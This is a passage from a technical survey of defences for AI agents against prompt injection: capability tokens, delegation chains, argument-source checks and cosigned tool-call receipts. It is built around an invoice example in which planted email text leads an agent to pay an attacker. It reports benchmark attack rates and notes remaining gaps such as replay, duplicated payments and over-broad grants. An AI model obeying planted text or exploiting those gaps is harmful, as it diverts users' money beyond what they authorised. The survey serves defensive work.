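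In Niyikiza's design, the holder signs the token's identifier, the name of the tool, all the arguments, the time and a fresh random identifier. A thief who intercepts this signed proof for a payment to the supplier can't use it to pay someone else. But the thief could resend it to repeat the same payment for up to a minute, because the enforcement point accepts proofs dated within about 30 seconds of its own clock. For any call with side effects, the design therefore requires the enforcement point to store each proof's random identifier and reject repeats.

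OAuth has a similar mechanism called DPoP, in which the holder signs the web address and method of each request. DPoP protects a token against theft but doesn't change what the token permits. A web address also wouldn't show which account a `send_money` call pays, so Niyikiza has the holder sign the arguments.

### A draft token format for agents

Niyikiza's draft combines narrowing by the holder, public-key checks and proof of possession in a format meant for tool calls. He submitted it to the IETF as an individual, so it is a proposal, not a standard. The latest version, 01, is dated 15 June 2026, replaced a first version from March and expires on 17 December 2026. Niyikiza works at Tenuo, which provides a reference implementation. *Agent Delegation Chain*, from September 2026, takes the same approach and is intended to converge with his draft. A third IETF draft also proposes a chain of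 key-bound tokens, using DPoP for proof of possession.

Each token contains the holder's public key, the times of issue and expiry, and a list of tools with constraints on their arguments. The `exact` constraint permits one value, `one_of` permits any value from a list, `range` sets numerical limits and `wildcard` permits anything. Other types forbid listed values, constrain arguments that are lists, or combine other constraints.

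A tool with no constraints accepts any arguments. But once the issuer constrains one argument, the enforcement point refuses any call that omits an argument listed in the token or adds one that isn't listed. It also refuses the call if the token contains a type of constraint it doesn't recognise, because skipping the constraint would silently remove a restriction.

The holder of a token can derive a new one, called a child, for another agent. Write C(T) for the set of all calls that token T permits, each consisting of a tool and its arguments. The central requirement is

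C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

These sets are usually infinite, so the enforcement point compares the constraints instead of listing the calls. It accepts a child that drops a tool, shortens a list of permitted values, or replaces a range with one number inside it. It rejects every replacement that the rules don't explicitly allow. For example, it rejects replacing a list of two permitted accounts with "any account except the landlord's", because that would admit accounts outside the list.

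Much of the security depends on these comparison rules, and their analysis is unfinished. An automated search found no case where they let a child token grant more than its parent, but the search covered at most eight constraints and eight values.

The draft also limits the length of the chain. Each token records the number of handovers since the first token and the maximum allowed. A holder can lower the maximum but can't raise it. Niyikiza warns against setting it too low, because agents that can't derive a narrow token may share a broad one instead. A child token also can't expire later than its parent.

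### The invoice as a two-step delegation

Suppose a company divides the invoice work among three agents. An office agent takes the user's request, an invoice agent reads the mailbox and a payment agent calls the bank. The company's authorisation server issues the office agent a root token, using account numbers from the company's list of approved payees. The office agent derives a token for the invoice agent before any agent reads the email, and the invoice agent later derives one for the payment agent.

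| Field | Root token | First derived token | Second derived token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Authorisation server | Office agent | Invoice agent |
| Holder | Office agent | Invoice agent | Payment agent |
| `read_email`, `get_balance` | Any arguments | Any arguments | Not included |
| `send_money`, account | Supplier or landlord | Supplier only | Supplier only |
| `send_money`, amount in euros | 0 to 5,000 | 0 to 1,500 | Exactly 1,200 |
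| Valid | 09:00 to 10:00 | 09:05 to 09:30 | 09:12 to 09:14 |
| Depth, and maximum | 0, and 2 | 1, and 2 | 2, and 2 |
| Hash of parent token | None | Hash of the root | Hash of the first derived token |

In the draft's notation, the permission in the last token looks like this:

```
"send_money": {
  "account": {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": "SUPPLIER-01"},
  "amount":  {"constraint_type": "exact", "value": 1200}
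}
```

The payment agent sends all three tokens with its call, along with its signed proof. A gateway in front of the bank already has the authorisation server's public key. It checks the chain as follows:

1. It verifies the root token's signature with the authorisation server's public key.
2. The root token contains the office agent's public key, which the gateway uses to verify the first derived token. That token contains the invoice agent's key, which verifies the second.
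3. At each link, it checks that the depth has risen by one, that the expiry time is no later than the parent's, that the hash matches the parent and that the permissions are no wider.
4. It compares the requested account and amount with the last token.
5. It verifies the proof with the payment agent's public key from the last token.

None of these steps needs a connection to the authorisation server or to the agents higher up the chain. The parent's hash ties a token to one task. If the office agent held two root tokens with similar permissions for different tasks, nobody could present a token derived for one task as part of the other.

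Now the invoice agent reads the stranger's message and derives a token for the payment agent with the attacker's account in place of the supplier's. The invoice agent can write and sign such a token, and its signature, depth, expiry time and hash are all valid. The gateway still rejects the chain at the third step, because the parent token permits only the supplier's account. If the payment agent uses its proper token but puts the attacker's account in the call, the gateway rejects the call at the fourth step.

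The same strictness can cause problems for an honest developer. If each payment should include a reference number, the invoice agent can't add that argument to a derived token. The authorisation server has to name the argument in the root token, with a wildcard if necessary.

The protection depends on the company having fixed the account number in advance. If the root and the first derived token had allowed any account, the invoice agent could have derived a token limited to the attacker's account, and the chain would have passed every check because this is a legitimate narrowing. Similarly, an attacker who misled the office agent could have diverted the payment meant for the landlord.

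### Parent tokens stay valid

Madden objected on the mailing list of the IETF's OAuth group that the payment agent in Niyikiza's draft receives the parent tokens in full and that these tokens remain valid. A macaroon's recipient, by contrast, never receives the earlier tags, so it can't go back to a broader version.

Niyikiza (2026) replied that this is deliberate, because an office agent may need to derive several tokens for different helpers while it keeps working. The payment agent can't use the parent tokens because it doesn't have the private keys they are bound to. This answers the objection as long as agents don't share keys. If one host keeps the keys of all three agents, an attacker who breaks into it can use the root token directly.

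Niyikiza says he didn't use HMAC because he expects the enforcement point to belong to a different organisation from the issuer, and the two shouldn't have to share a secret.

### Two formats and their cost

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, which combines capability tokens with agent identification and defines how to send the tokens over MCP. Niyikiza leaves this to each deployment. Prakash implemented the protocol in Python and Rust.

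The compact format is for an agent that calls a tool directly. It is a JSON Web Token, a common format for signed data, and lists the issuer, the holder, the permitted tools, a budget, a maximum depth and an expiry time. The holder can't narrow it. The chained format uses Biscuit. Each agent that delegates adds a block with the recipient's name, narrower permissions and a reason for the handover. In one of Prakash's examples, an agent that may search, send email and spend 500 cents gives a research agent permission to search and spend 100 cents. At the end, the agent that did the work can add a signed report of the result.

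Prakash measured the size of each format and the average time to verify it on an Apple M3 Max.

| Format | Handovers | Size, Python / Rust (bytes) | Verification, Python / Rust (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | None | 356 / 356 | 0.189 / 0.049 |
| Chained | 0 | 444 / 520 | 0.110 / 0.188 |
| Chained | 1 | 832 / 940 | 0.178 / 0.292 |
| Chained | 3 | 1,512 / 1,696 | 0.315 / 0.516 |
| Chained | 5 | 2,196 / 2,448 | 0.447 / 0.745 |

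Each handover after the first adds 340 to 380 bytes. Even five handovers fit comfortably in a web request's header, which servers often limit to 8 kilobytes. Niyikiza's tokens are larger, at about 1 to 4 kilobytes each, and he advises sending a chain in the request body.

A call to an MCP server on the same machine took 0.301 ms without authentication, 0.523 ms with a compact token and 0.481 ms with a chained one. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, narrowing and verifying the tokens took 2.35 ms out of an average of 2,749 ms, or 0.086%, and the model accounted for nearly all the rest. Prakash didn't test the protocol with real users, under sustained load or between data centres.

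Prakash recommends a simple default profile that checks only the tool, the budget, the depth and the time. It doesn't check the tool's other arguments, such as the account number, so in the invoice example a token for `send_money` with a budget of 1,200 euros would also allow a payment to the attacker. To prevent this, a company would have to write its own Datalog rule for the account number under one of the richer profiles. The most permissive profile allows recursive rules, which an attacker could use to keep the enforcement point busy, so the protocol stops evaluating after 1,000 iterations.

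The tokens also don't prevent replay before they expire. Prakash relies on the network connection to prevent it, whereas Niyikiza requires a signed proof for each call. A token is useful only if the tool requires it. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the company Knostic, which found no authentication on any of them.

### Revocation

Suppose the company learns at 09:13 that someone has stolen the payment agent's private key. The gateway doesn't check with anyone whether a key has been stolen, so it will accept the last token until it expires at 09:14. If the token had been valid for a day, the thief could have used it for the rest of the day.

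Birgisson and colleagues describe four ways to withdraw authority. The issuer can give tokens very short lifetimes, or require fresh evidence with each request. The enforcement point can consult an outside record, such as a list of revoked tokens. Finally, the issuer can split a credential into parts that the holder must collect again before using it.

If tokens have short lifetimes, the gateway can check them offline, but agents have to obtain new ones more often. A revocation list can withdraw a long-lived token immediately, but only if the gateway checks the current list for every call. If the gateway downloads a copy every five minutes, a revoked token can keep working for up to five minutes. If the list is unavailable, the gateway must either block legitimate calls or accept tokens that may have been revoked.

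Niyikiza's draft relies on tokens expiring and leaves it to other specifications to define how individual tokens are revoked. He recommends that the final token in a chain be valid only for as long as one tool call should take, and he regards the loss of fine-grained revocation as unavoidable when tokens are checked offline. He suggests that a later document could define revocation by descent, so that revoking the invoice agent's token would also invalidate the payment agent's without affecting the office agent's other work.

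According to Biscuit's documentation, revoking a token likewise requires records kept outside it. Each block has a unique revocation identifier, so a service can list one block's identifier and reject every token that contains that block. Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour. An agent's published identity document can point to a revocation list, but neither of his implementations checks that list.

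### Spending limits

The last token in the invoice example permits payments of exactly 1,200 euros, but it doesn't limit how many can be made. The payment agent could sign a second proof with a new random identifier and pay the supplier twice before 09:14. The check for repeated proofs wouldn't catch this, because the second proof is new. Niyikiza acknowledges that his tokens don't restrict the number or order of permitted calls.

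Delegation can multiply the spending further. The invoice agent, which can authorise payments of up to 1,500 euros, could derive ten tokens with that same limit. All ten would be valid because the gateway compares each token with its parent and doesn't add up the limits of all the tokens derived from that parent.

The budgets in Prakash's protocol have the same limitation. A token with a budget of 50 authorises up to 50 cents, but the protocol keeps no running balance. The enforcement point checks only that the declared budget isn't negative, so the software that runs the agents has to track the total.

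Enforcing a total requires a live record of what the agents have spent. Before each payment, the enforcement point must check the remaining budget and reserve the amount, then release it if the payment fails. Gateways that enforce the same budget must share this record. Otherwise two of them could read the same 1,200-euro balance at the same moment and each approve a payment against it. A company could avoid the shared record by dividing the budget between gateways in advance, but then neither of two gateways with 600 euros each could pay the 1,200-euro invoice.

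For the invoice, the bank can keep the record with little extra work, because it already processes every payment from the account. It could treat the last token as single-use and refuse its identifier after the first successful payment. If an agent spends money through many unrelated services, no single service handles all its payments, so someone would have to run a budget service that every gateway can reach. The gateways could still verify the signatures and the chain offline, but they couldn't approve a payment while the budget service was down.

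## What capability tokens stop and what they let through

The security case for capability tokens rests on three premises:

1. A hijacked model can only propose calls.
2. The enforcement point refuses any call that a valid token doesn't cover.
3. Whoever issued the token did so for the user's task and granted no more than the task needs.

If all three premises hold, planted text can do no more harm than the grant allows, even if it takes over the model completely. Somebody has to choose that limit, and the third premise holds only if they choose it well.

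### Refusing calls outside the grant

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, tested the second premise separately from the model's behaviour. The model read the planted text and chose a call once, and Hagverdiyev then sent that same call to a simulated service with four different credentials. One was a broad token that allowed any action. The other three allowed only listed actions on listed resources, and one of them also required proof of possession. Most studies instead rerun the agent with each defence, so a model may attempt a theft in one run and not in the next.

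The test used five small models and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, email and payments. Together, the models chose 2,054 calls outside the user's task. With the broad token, 1,649 of these went through. With each of the limited credentials, the service let none through and refused no legitimate calls. Proof of possession made no difference here because the attacks misled the agent rather than stealing its token.

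As Hagverdiyev points out, a working check should produce zero. The researcher also wrote the list of permitted actions for every scenario, so the test assumes the third premise.

The first premise does not fully hold when a permitted call runs other code. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) gives the example of `pytest`, which runs a software project's tests. An agent that runs `pytest` also runs whatever code the project contains, including code from an attacker. The enforcement point checks only the approved command, so the developer also needs to run `pytest` in a sandbox.

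### What frameworks check by default

The second premise fails wherever there is no enforcement point. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) set out eight requirements for systems in which agents delegate to one another. For example, each handover may only narrow authority, a stolen credential must be useless elsewhere, and code outside the model must make the decision. They ran a LangGraph agent with a script in place of the model, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and read MCP's authorisation specification.

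By default, the three frameworks met none of the requirements. MCP fully met one, short-lived credentials, and partly met several others, but it has no way to narrow permissions as they pass from one agent to the next. Two of the paper's tables conflict on whether MCP covers key rotation, revocation and audit, so the details for MCP need care. The result for LangGraph matches Mellafe Zuvic's separate audit.

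Dantuluri and Sundi then wrote a broker, about 160 lines of Python, that sits between agents and tools. At each handover it issues a narrower, short-lived token tied to the recipient's identity, and it checks every call. They tested four threats: an agent misled into misusing its authority, a stolen token, an agent seeking extra permissions and a compromised helper agent. All four succeeded against a default setup, but the broker blocked them. It also resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged or altered tokens. Across 2,000 random scenarios, a compromised helper could reach an average of 1.5 actions, compared with all 8,100 when it held a broad token.

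This is evidence that the code works as intended, but of little else. The same two people wrote the threats, the vulnerable setup and the broker, and no language model took part. The forged tokens mostly test a standard cryptographic method that nobody expected to fail. The figure of 1.5 is the average size of the tasks their scenarios delegated. The broker can only refuse calls outside the grant, so the misled agent in their test must have attempted something it had no permission to do. An agent with permission to pay any account could still have paid the attacker.

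The stolen token was useless only because the attacker couldn't pass as the agent it belonged to. When the researchers let the attacker present that agent's identity, the token worked. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code.

### Seven conditions for one payment

AGENTCAP puts off the decision until the model proposes a call. The software that connects the agent to its tools then asks a policy engine for a token. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao have the engine issue one only if seven conditions hold:

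- The engine hasn't sandboxed the agent for earlier misbehaviour.
- The requested tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Protected arguments, such as a payment's recipient, come from an acceptable source.
- The policy permits the purpose that the agent declares.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent already holds tokens for any steps that must come first.
- The new token wouldn't create a forbidden combination with tokens the agent already holds.

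In the sample policy for `send_money`, a token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must first obtain a token for `get_balance`, and the recipient is a protected argument. A separate gateway checks the token's signature, expiry, remaining budget and holder before forwarding the call.

Most of these conditions would not stop the theft in the invoice example. The tool is in the catalogue, and the agent has checked the balance. The model supplies the purpose of the call, so a hijacked model can give the purpose as paying a bill.

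The trust score falls only after something has gone wrong. By default it starts at 0.8, loses 30% after each refusal or other anomaly, and recovers by 1% of its distance from 1 after each normal outcome. The third anomaly triggers the sandbox. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments, so with the default settings one refusal would lower the score to 0.56 and stop all payments until 79 normal outcomes had restored it. An attacker could use this to block the user's payment. Agents still completed most tasks under attack in the benchmarks, so either the benchmarks used different settings or this rarely happened.

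Only the source check can then distinguish the supplier's account number from the attacker's. The policy's author marks the user's request and selected application fields as trusted, and free text such as emails as untrusted. The engine records where each value came from and refuses a protected argument if its value came only from untrusted text. If the user typed the supplier's account number into the request, the engine allows the honest payment and refuses the theft, even though the agent has read the stranger's email. The simple planner with information-flow labels would have refused both. If the supplier's number appears only in the invoice, AGENTCAP also refuses both.

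### Results on two benchmarks

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AGENTCAP on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 949 attacked cases. InjecAgent has 1,054 attacked cases, in which the attacker tries to harm the user directly or steal data. They also built 51 attack-free cases from InjecAgent's 17 user tasks. In each pair of figures, the first is the result without AGENTCAP and the second is the result with it.

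| Benchmark and model | Attack success (%) | User's task completed under attack (%) | Change in tasks completed without an attack (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63 → 5.09 | 73.61 → 74.88 | −3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23 → 0.00 | 75.68 → 75.04 | −7.2 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24 → 8.63 | 74.10 → 62.24 | −11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95 → 0.00 | 72.96 → 65.37 | −5.9 |

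They ran each condition once. The drops in attack success are far too large to be due to chance, but a difference of a point or two in completed tasks could be.

Three kinds of attack still succeeded with GPT-4o. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, some used an argument that the policy didn't protect, and some put the false value in a field that nobody had marked as untrusted. Better policies could have stopped the last two kinds.

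The policies in these tests were probably better than most companies could write. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, and froze them before the runs. They didn't tailor any rule to an attack's wording, but they knew in advance every task users would request.

They also compared AGENTCAP with *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) on AgentDojo. In Progent, a language model writes the permissions for each task from the user's request. With GPT-4o, Progent completed 68.04% of tasks without an attack and 59.64% under attack, while AGENTCAP completed 78.35% and 74.88%. Progent's generated rules often refused legitimate arguments that the model hadn't anticipated.

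Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also report a lower attack success rate for AGENTCAP than for Progent, so more than 5.09% of attacks must have got past Progent with GPT-4o. But Shi and colleagues, who built Progent, measured only 1.0% with the same model. The attacks were not quite the same, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao restored two attacker goals that Progent's released code leaves out. Shi and colleagues also manually allowed harmless read-only tools in their own test. Each team got the better result for its own system, and the comparison is mainly between permissions that people wrote in advance and permissions that a model wrote on the spot.

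### The token and the source check

The benchmark tests can't show how much of AGENTCAP's success comes from its tokens and how much from checking where arguments came from, because all seven conditions were active in every AGENTCAP run. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao did test some parts in five small scenarios. In one, AGENTCAP blocked all three malicious calls, while a version with only a time limit and a call budget let eight calls through before the budget ran out. Short lifetimes and call limits alone are therefore not enough. But that scenario tests the required earlier steps and the source check together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

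Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, tested a source check that doesn't use tokens. Their system, PACT, gives each argument a role, such as "target" for a recipient, web address or file path, and "content" for the body of an email. Text from outside may supply content but not a target, so an agent can email someone a summary of a hostile web page without the page determining the recipient.

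On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, PACT raised the share of attacks that failed from 88.9% to 100%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 59.8% to 46.4%. There were only 27 attacker goals, so 88.9% means 24 failed without any defence, and PACT stopped the other three. For two of the five models, the paper's text gives 96.3% where its table gives 100%, a difference of one attack.

The controlled scenarios better show why such a check works. When Fan and colleagues stopped PACT from carrying a value's origin from one step to the next, it blocked 80% of attacks instead of 100%. When they removed the roles, it still blocked every attack but completed only 40% of the tasks. The scenarios assumed that each value's source was correctly identified. On 20 real MCP tools, PACT's automatic method identified the source correctly only 77.4% of the time.

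Tokens and source checks therefore stop different attacks. Hagverdiyev's limited credentials stopped calls to tools or resources outside the task without a source check. In the invoice example, the tool is part of the task, so a token stops the theft only if the issuer already had the right account number. Otherwise, stopping the theft depends on the source check. AGENTCAP's policy engine could apply that check without issuing a token, because it decides just before each call. The token is still useful when a gateway elsewhere has to verify the decision, or when an agent passes part of its permission to another agent.

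### Broad tokens and tokens for one exact action

A company can also reduce the harm by making each token narrower, but then someone or something has to make more decisions. For the invoice agent, the choices might look like this:

| The token allows | Decisions needed | What a misled agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Any payment, all day | One a day | Pay the attacker |
| Payments of up to 5,000 euros to approved payees, for an hour | One per batch of invoices | Pay the wrong payee or amount, or pay a bill twice |
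| One payment of 1,200 euros to the supplier's account | One per invoice | Make that payment |

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) takes the narrowest option further by including in the token a hash of the exact action and a hash of the data on which the approval was based. Before acting, the program that carries out the action checks these hashes against the requested action and the current data. If the agent changes the recipient, or someone edits the supplier's record after the approval, the token is void. The system must then decide again or take a safer action, such as drafting the payment for a human to approve.

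This guarantees that the approved call is the one that runs, but the approval can still be wrong. Approval by a person has the same weakness as the confirmation box. In Chen's design, software makes the decision instead, by estimating the possible loss from each risky action and deducting it from a budget. Payments below a fixed cap can count as approved in advance, with nothing deducted. If this applies to invoice payments and the cap is above 1,200 euros, the system would let the payment to the attacker through.

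### Letting software choose the grant

Narrow tokens would be practical if software could work out the right grant from the user's request alone. The request comes from the user, so an attacker can't plant anything in it. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, a system that works this way. The paper answers the objection that natural language is too ambiguous for precise permissions by pointing to escrow and Ethereum smart contracts, where people already authorise a particular transaction instead of a whole class of operations.

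Progent's results also support this view. With GPT-4o, Shi and colleagues reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 2.5% using only permissions that the model wrote from the request before it had seen any outside text. The agent still completed about as many tasks.

However, people often leave out details that the grant needs. Hagverdiyev reports that PAuth authorised 71 of 100 tasks in their original wording without asking the user, and all 100 after the wording was refined. From "pay the supplier's invoice", software can infer that the agent needs `send_money`, but it can't infer an account number that isn't in the request. The software has to look the number up in a trusted list, ask the user, or leave the account unrestricted.

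Sometimes even the tools a task needs are unknown at the start. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to do what Alice's email says. The agent learns only after reading the email that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary on Slack. A system that never expands the agent's permissions would block this task, but one that expands them whenever a message calls for it would also do so when the message comes from an attacker.

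Progent handles this by letting the model propose new rules as it learns more. A solver, a program that decides logical formulas, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones didn't. If they would, they need approval before taking effect. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval. No attack succeeded when a human reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion.

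The 1.0% that Shi and colleagues report as their main result comes from a different setting, in which the system automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The result shows that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible rules, but the solver's check did not help stop attacks in this setting.

Bouras and colleagues studied how to divide a grant among agents. Their system, CapScope, protects coding agents that repair software. A separate model proposes a maximum set of permissions based on the developer's request and the names of the project's files, without seeing the files' contents. The host freezes that set before any agent reads the files, and keeps the permissions in its own table instead of giving the agents tokens. Each agent gets only part of the set. For example, the agent that runs the tests can't edit the source code.

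Of the 75 attacked repairs in each condition, the attack succeeded in 47 with no restrictions, 33 when all agents shared one set of permissions written for the task, and 3 with CapScope. The shared permissions still left many attacks possible because the agent that read the planted text also had the permissions meant for another agent.

CapScope completed 68 of the 75 repairs, compared with 72 without restrictions. In two of its seven failures, the model had left out a permission the repair needed. The three successful attacks worked because either a grant was wider than the subtask required or planted text influenced which permissions within the maximum an agent received. The average run took 316 seconds instead of 145, partly because agents kept retrying calls that CapScope had refused. The study covered one model and five small Python projects, so larger jobs may produce more mistakes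 in the grant.

### Misuse within the grant

Even a grant that fits the task exactly allows some attacks. In an early trial, Hagverdiyev saw an agent with a limited credential pay a legitimate bill twice. The credential, like Niyikiza's tokens, didn't limit the number of calls. Bouras and colleagues note that an agent with permission to read one file and write another can copy secrets between them. A source check like PACT's also lets outside text into the body of an email, and that text can be false or harmful.

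Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. They give the example of a seller who tricks an agent into choosing the seller's product from several valid options. The purchase uses the right tool, and the user did ask the agent to choose.

It can also be hard to tell which tools to allow. On Agent Security Bench, a benchmark with ten kinds of agent, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of the tools the task needed. Shi and colleagues think that even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing in advance which tools to trust. When they used that knowledge to write rules by hand, no attack succeeded.

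## Cosigned calls: what two signatures prove

Suppose 1,200 euros went to the wrong account. The company believes its agent sent the supplier's account number, but the bank insists it received the attacker's. Each has a log that supports its version, and each could have edited that log. A cosigned call is a tool call whose record is valid only when both the caller and the tool have signed it. Neither side can change the record alone, and either can show it to an outsider.

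### Connections, one-sided receipts and approvals

Two computers can also prove their identities to each other when they open a connection. This mutual authentication keeps impostors out while the connection lasts, but it leaves little evidence afterward. In TLS, the protocol that secures most web traffic, both ends share the keys that protect the messages, so either could have forged a transcript.

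With a one-sided receipt, only one party vouches for the call. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026), the host runs each tool and tags a receipt with a secret key that the model can't read. If the model's output describes a mailbox search with no matching receipt, the host's operator can tell that the search never happened. But the operator also has the key and could write a false receipt. The draft *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) defines receipts with the same weakness, because a gateway's operator signs the records of the gateway's own decisions.

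*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes Sello, a protocol in which the service that receives a call signs a receipt, encrypts it for the agent's owner and publishes it in a public log. If the service is a bank, for example, a hijacked agent can't forge the bank's signature, so the owner can find out what the agent did. However, the bank gets no signature from the agent on the payment order.

Human approval adds judgement that cosigning doesn't, because software on both sides of a cosigned call can sign without anyone looking at the call. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes a screen that shows a reviewer the consequences of a call and ties the approval to the exact arguments reviewed.

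### agent-toolprint step by step

agent-toolprint is a small open-source library with a written specification for cosigned calls. A call goes through five steps:

1. The agent calls the tool, and the tool returns its response.
2. The agent's side fills in a record of the call.
3. It puts the record into canonical form, which fixes the order of the fields and the formatting, so the same record always gives the same bytes.
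4. It signs those bytes with the agent's private key and sends the record to the tool.
5. The tool signs the same bytes with its own key and returns the record with both signatures.

For the invoice, the main part of the record would look like this:

```
"agent":  {"did": "did:key:...", "key_id": "payment-agent"},
"tool":   {"did": "did:key:...", "key_id": "bank"},
"call":   {"name": "send_money", "args_hash": "sha256:..."},
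"result": {"status": "ok", "response_hash": "sha256:..."}
```

The record also contains the time, a unique identifier and a random value that helps detect copies. It can refer to an earlier record that it follows from.

Anyone who has the record can verify it offline. The verifier checks that:

- the record has exactly two signatures, the agent's first and the tool's second, under the keys named in the record;
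- the signed bytes are in canonical form;
- both signatures are valid;
- the hashes match the arguments and the response, if somebody supplies them;
- the time is within 24 hours of the present, unless the verifier turns this check off.

A record signed by only the agent or only the tool is invalid because, according to the specification, one party's signature doesn't show that the other took part.

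Because the record contains only hashes, the company and the bank must keep the original arguments and response elsewhere. If both have deleted them, nobody can tell which payment the two signatures cover. The hashes also give limited privacy, since anyone who suspects a particular account and amount can hash them and compare the results.

In the current version, a party's identity is just an encoded public key. The verifier can confirm which keys signed, but confirming that one of them belongs to the bank requires another source. In the quickstart example for agent-toolprint's Rust version, a single program creates both keys and signs for both sides, and the result passes verification.

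According to agent-toolprint's readme, the countersigning function checks that the record is well formed. Before countersigning, the tool's developer must separately compare the hashes with the call that the tool handled, or the bank might sign a false record from the agent.

### XAIP and Signet

*Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)* (xkumakichi, 2026) proposes a format in which the two signatures come from different parties. The "Agent" is the program that used the tool, and the "Caller" is whoever delegated the work to it. In the invoice example, these could be the payment agent and the office agent. The format doesn't require the bank to sign anything.

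The payment agent sends the record to the office agent, which may decline to sign it. The receipt is still valid with only the payment agent's signature, and whoever relies on it decides how much weight to give it. Before signing, the office agent should at least confirm that it delegated this task, but the format doesn't require it to check the result. An XAIP receipt with both signatures can therefore show who delegated the payment without showing that the bank received it.

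Signet, a project by William Hou that the company Prismer-AI publishes, collects a signature from the tool as well as the agent. willamhou's *Is that MCP request actually from your AI agent* explains that the agent first signs the request. Before acting, the server checks that the signature is valid, that the key is on its trusted list, that the request is recent and meant for this server, and that the tool's name and arguments match what the agent signed. After the tool runs, the server signs the agent's signed request together with a hash of the response.

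The agent never signs the result in this design. If the bank sent one response and signed the hash of another, the agent could detect the mismatch but couldn't prove which response it had received. In agent-toolprint, both sides sign the same response hash.

### Agreement before the call and evidence after it

A missing signature can stop a payment only if somebody checks for it before the money moves. A record that contains a hash of the bank's response can't be complete by then, because the response doesn't exist yet. The projects differ in when each side signs:

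| Design | Signs before the tool acts | Signs afterwards | Can a missing signature block this call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent-toolprint | Nobody | Agent, then tool | No |
| XAIP | Nobody | Agent, then optionally the party that delegated the work | No |
| Signet, with checks at the server | Agent | Tool | Yes, if the agent's is missing |
| Sello | Nobody | Tool | No |

Signet's server can refuse an unsigned request, but it adds its own signature too late to block a call. None of these designs requires both sides to sign before the tool acts. A bank could require both signatures by signing the exact payment order, waiting for the agent to sign the same order, and only then sending the money. The bank would need a second record for the result.

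Developers can also install Signet in ways that give up the check before the call. According to Prismer-AI's *signet*, the plugins for the coding agents Claude Code and Codex sign after a tool has run. With OpenAI's Agents SDK, Signet can sign only the tool's name, because the SDK doesn't yet give it the arguments. The signature on a payment would then not show whether the recipient was the supplier or the attacker.

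Signet can also check a call against a policy file before signing, and refuse to sign if the policy forbids it. In the invoice example, a rule that allows payments only to the supplier would stop the theft, even without a second signature.

*Tool-Use Binding* (2026), an individual draft from September, covers only the moment before the call. It describes a host that consumes a single-use permission tied to a hash of the arguments, so an approved search can't become a sent message. This scheme is closer to a capability token than to a cosigned call.

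### Receipts as a condition for later calls

Receipts from one call can be used to decide whether to allow the next. *Cryptographic Attestation of Tool Responses for Gating Autonomous Agent Actions* (2026), an anonymous technical disclosure, describes a gate that refuses an action unless the agent presents valid receipts from earlier tools. The tool that answered signs each receipt, which contains hashes of the request and response, the caller's identifier, a timestamp and a single-use random value.

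For the invoice, the company could provide a tool called `check_payee` that looks up account numbers in its list of approved payees. The agent looks up the supplier's account, and the tool returns "approved" with a signed receipt. The agent sends the receipt to the bank's gate with the payment order. The order contains the account number, so the gate can compute the expected hashes of a matching lookup and an "approved" response.

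If a hijacked agent attaches this receipt to a payment to the attacker, the request hash doesn't match, because the lookup was for another account. If the agent looks up the attacker's account instead, the tool signs a different response. The gate also rejects old receipts and ones it has already accepted. It could require a second receipt from the company's purchasing system to confirm the amount.

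The protection depends on which receipts the gate requires. A gate that required only a receipt from `get_balance` wouldn't stop the theft, since the hijacked agent can make a real balance check before paying the attacker. The gate doesn't need the agent's signature on these receipts, because it relies on the payee list itself and not on the agent's account of it.

Systems can use receipts in a similar way when they revoke permissions. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) suggests that a system doing high-impact work could pause new tool calls until the gateways send receipts confirming that they are enforcing a revocation. In one experiment, an agent made only 31 more calls across 17 runs after a gateway refused it. When the revocation notice failed to reach some gateways, the agent made 344 calls that were allowed, and 145 of its actions took effect.

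xkumakichi suggests another condition for payments. A payment service could ask an agent for recent receipts before letting it start a payment, and require cosigned ones above a certain value. Such receipts describe the agent's past calls, so a good history wouldn't reveal that someone had hijacked the agent that morning.

### What the signatures leave open

If both signatures on an agent-toolprint record verify, two private keys signed the same unaltered record. Both parties may still be mistaken or lying, so verification can't prove that the call "happened as described", although the specification claims it does. An early version of the XAIP draft claimed that cosigning prevents one party from fabricating a record. In June 2026, xkumakichi replaced this with the narrower claim that cosigning ties both parties to the same record.

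Even two honest signatures on a result may prove less than they seem to, because signing a report of success doesn't check what changed. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to change an invoice's status in a database from "pending" to "paid". The agent can send a well-formed request, the tool can pass it on and the database can report success without anyone checking that the lasting change was the one the business approved.

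The signatures also don't show what the user wanted, because the host signs for the agent and will sign any call the model proposes unless some other rule stops it.

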